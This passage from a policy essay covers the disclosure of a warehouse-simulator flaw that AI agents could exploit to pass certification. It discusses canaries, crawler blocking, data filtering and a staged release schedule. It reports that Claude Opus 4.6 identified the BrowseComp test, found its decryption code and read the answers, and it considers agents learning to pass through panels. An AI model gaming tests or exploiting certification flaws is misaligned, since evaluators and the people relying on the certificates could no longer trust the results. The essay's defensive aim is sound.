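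A canary string in a flaw report is better for detecting that a model has seen the report than for preventing it. If a new model can complete the string, testers should assume that it has learned about the flaw. If it can't, it may still have learned about the flaw from a copy of the report that left the string out. If all flaw reports used the same canary, an agent with a search engine could also find them easily by searching for it.

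Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. TollBit found that 3.3 per cent of AI bots' requests did so in the last quarter of 2024, and about 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. The company helps websites charge AI firms for access, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Even if its figures are too high, a single crawler that ignores the file can copy a report.

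A login wall is stronger because a crawler without an account can't read the page, but it doesn't stop readers with accounts from quoting the page elsewhere. A security advisory and at least one excerpt from the team's write-up repeated the explanation of Lean's July kernel bug on other websites within weeks.

Filtering works on copies as well as originals, because it selects documents by their content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data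 Filtering* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Its filter lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's score above chance.

Both experiments removed a whole subject, which is easier to recognise than one paragraph about forks and panels. A filter broad enough to catch every report of missed contacts would probably also remove ordinary lessons on game physics. The models that auditors use to look for simulator flaws would then be trained without that material too.

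None of these tools works unless developers cooperate, and filtering doesn't stop an agent from looking up the information that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. In March 2026 Anthropic described a case involving BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of web search. The test's 1,266 questions and answers are encrypted, with the canary string as the password. Claude Opus 4.6 twice suspected that it was taking a test, identified the test, found the decryption code and a copy of the file online, and read the answers.

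A finder should therefore use these tools, which cost little, but should not move any date forward because of them.

### A schedule for the warehouse flaw

The schedule below assumes that the maintainer shares its source code only with customers and that an independent centre coordinates the disclosure. Five people see the full report: the finder, two of the maintainer's engineers, one person at the centre and one auditor. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 1 per cent per person per month, the report has an 86 per cent chance of staying secret for 90 days.

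| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finder | Posts a salted hash and sends all five parts to the maintainer and the centre |
| 2 | Maintainer, then centre | The maintainer confirms the flaw. The centre tells the regulator and known certificate holders which certificates are in doubt and how badly, and advises them to cap robots at 1 m/s and certify no new agents |
| 7 | Centre | Publishes part 1 and asks anyone else using versions 3.1 to 3.6 to get in touch |
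| 20 | Maintainer and centre | The maintainer sends customers the corrected simulator, and the centre publishes part 2 |
| 30 | Auditor | Finishes recounting collisions from positions that the holders supplied |
| 35 | Centre | Publishes part 3, with what each holder has done |
| 70 | Warehouse company | Finishes re-verification, after 50 days of computing |
| 90 | Regulator, then centre | The regulator withdraws every affected certificate that its holder has neither re-verified nor capped. The centre publishes parts 4 and 5, and the salt |
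| 180 | Finder | Publishes everything if the centre has not |

The auditor does the recount so that the holders don't need to know what the recount checks for. The day 7 notice leaves out the speed cap for the same reason, but people who run untracked copies can ask the centre for the cap.

Three events should bring the later parts forward:

- Someone publishes the trigger, or enough to work it out.
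- The recount shows that an agent has already learned to pass through panels. Every holder should then get part 4 at once.
- The holders re-verify or cap everything before day 90, so there is nothing left to wait for.

If the maintainer has no fix by day 30, the regulator should suspend the affected certificates, but the centre need not publish the trigger.

### The same schedule with a leak on day 30

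Suppose that on day 30 one of the maintainer's engineers asks for help on a public forum, naming the simulator and describing how a fork gets through a panel. The engineer deletes the post an hour later, but a search engine has already copied it.

The centre should assume that agents and their developers can now read the trigger, and make sure the people protecting themselves have it too. On day 31 it publishes the remaining parts. Anyone who has read the post can write the script, so keeping it back would only slow down the owners of private copies.

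The same day, the regulator leaves certificates with a 1 m/s cap in force and limits every other affected certificate to agents that have no search tool and whose weights the company saved before day 30. Re-verification continues and still ends on day 70.

| | As planned | Leak on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger becomes public | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Last uncorrected, uncapped certificate ends | Day 90 | Day 90 |
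| Days on which an agent with search could exploit such a certificate | 0 | 60, or 1 if the regulator acts on day 31 |
| First model trained on the text, with a 180-day lag | Day 270 | Day 210 |
| The same, with a 90-day lag | Day 180 | Day 120 |

Even with the shorter lag, no model trained on the leaked post comes out before the last vulnerable certificate ends. The leak therefore does its damage through search, and the regulator can prevent nearly all of it by acting within a day. The training risk is avoided only because of the withdrawal on day 90. If one company's certificate stayed in force until day 400, as in the earlier calculation, there would be 190 days in which a new model could have learned about the flaw in training.

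A leak may also be wrong. If someone posts a false explanation of the flaw, the centre will want to deny it, but a series of denials would help readers find the true explanation by elimination. The centre should say in advance that it never comments on guesses, and then keep to that policy.

### Who should coordinate

The maintainer can confirm and fix the flaw fastest, but it has reason to understate the flaw and delay publishing it. This conflict of interest is worse when one company builds both the simulator and the agent, as Waymo does, because admitting the flaw casts doubt on its main product.

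Only a regulator can suspend certificates, but it also accepted them, so a serious flaw reflects badly on its own checks. Government bodies may also want to keep a flaw secret for their own use. The NSA, for example, protects American networks but also gathers intelligence by breaking other countries' codes. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) carries a report that the NSA asked the two companies to suspend their cryptography research. A road-safety authority has no such interest in a simulator flaw, but a defence ministry that buys drones might.

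An independent centre has less to gain from delay, but it needs funding, and its experts have usually worked for the industry. Members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group serve in a personal capacity, but according to The Block, one is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a blockchain company, and another advises a cryptocurrency investor. A panel on driving simulators would have the same difficulty, since most people who understand the simulators work for companies that make them. The panel should publish its members' interests and exclude members from cases involving their employers.

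The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University is the existing body closest to what is needed. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, it is the only one that takes reports about any AI system, accepts anonymous ones, coordinates with other organisations and allows public disclosure. Two of those researchers work at the centre, which depends on US government money.

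In the safest arrangement, the centre manages the release schedule and publishes each part of the report, the regulator suspends certificates, and the maintainer repairs the simulator. The finder keeps a copy of the report and the right to publish it on day 180, so none of the three can suppress it.
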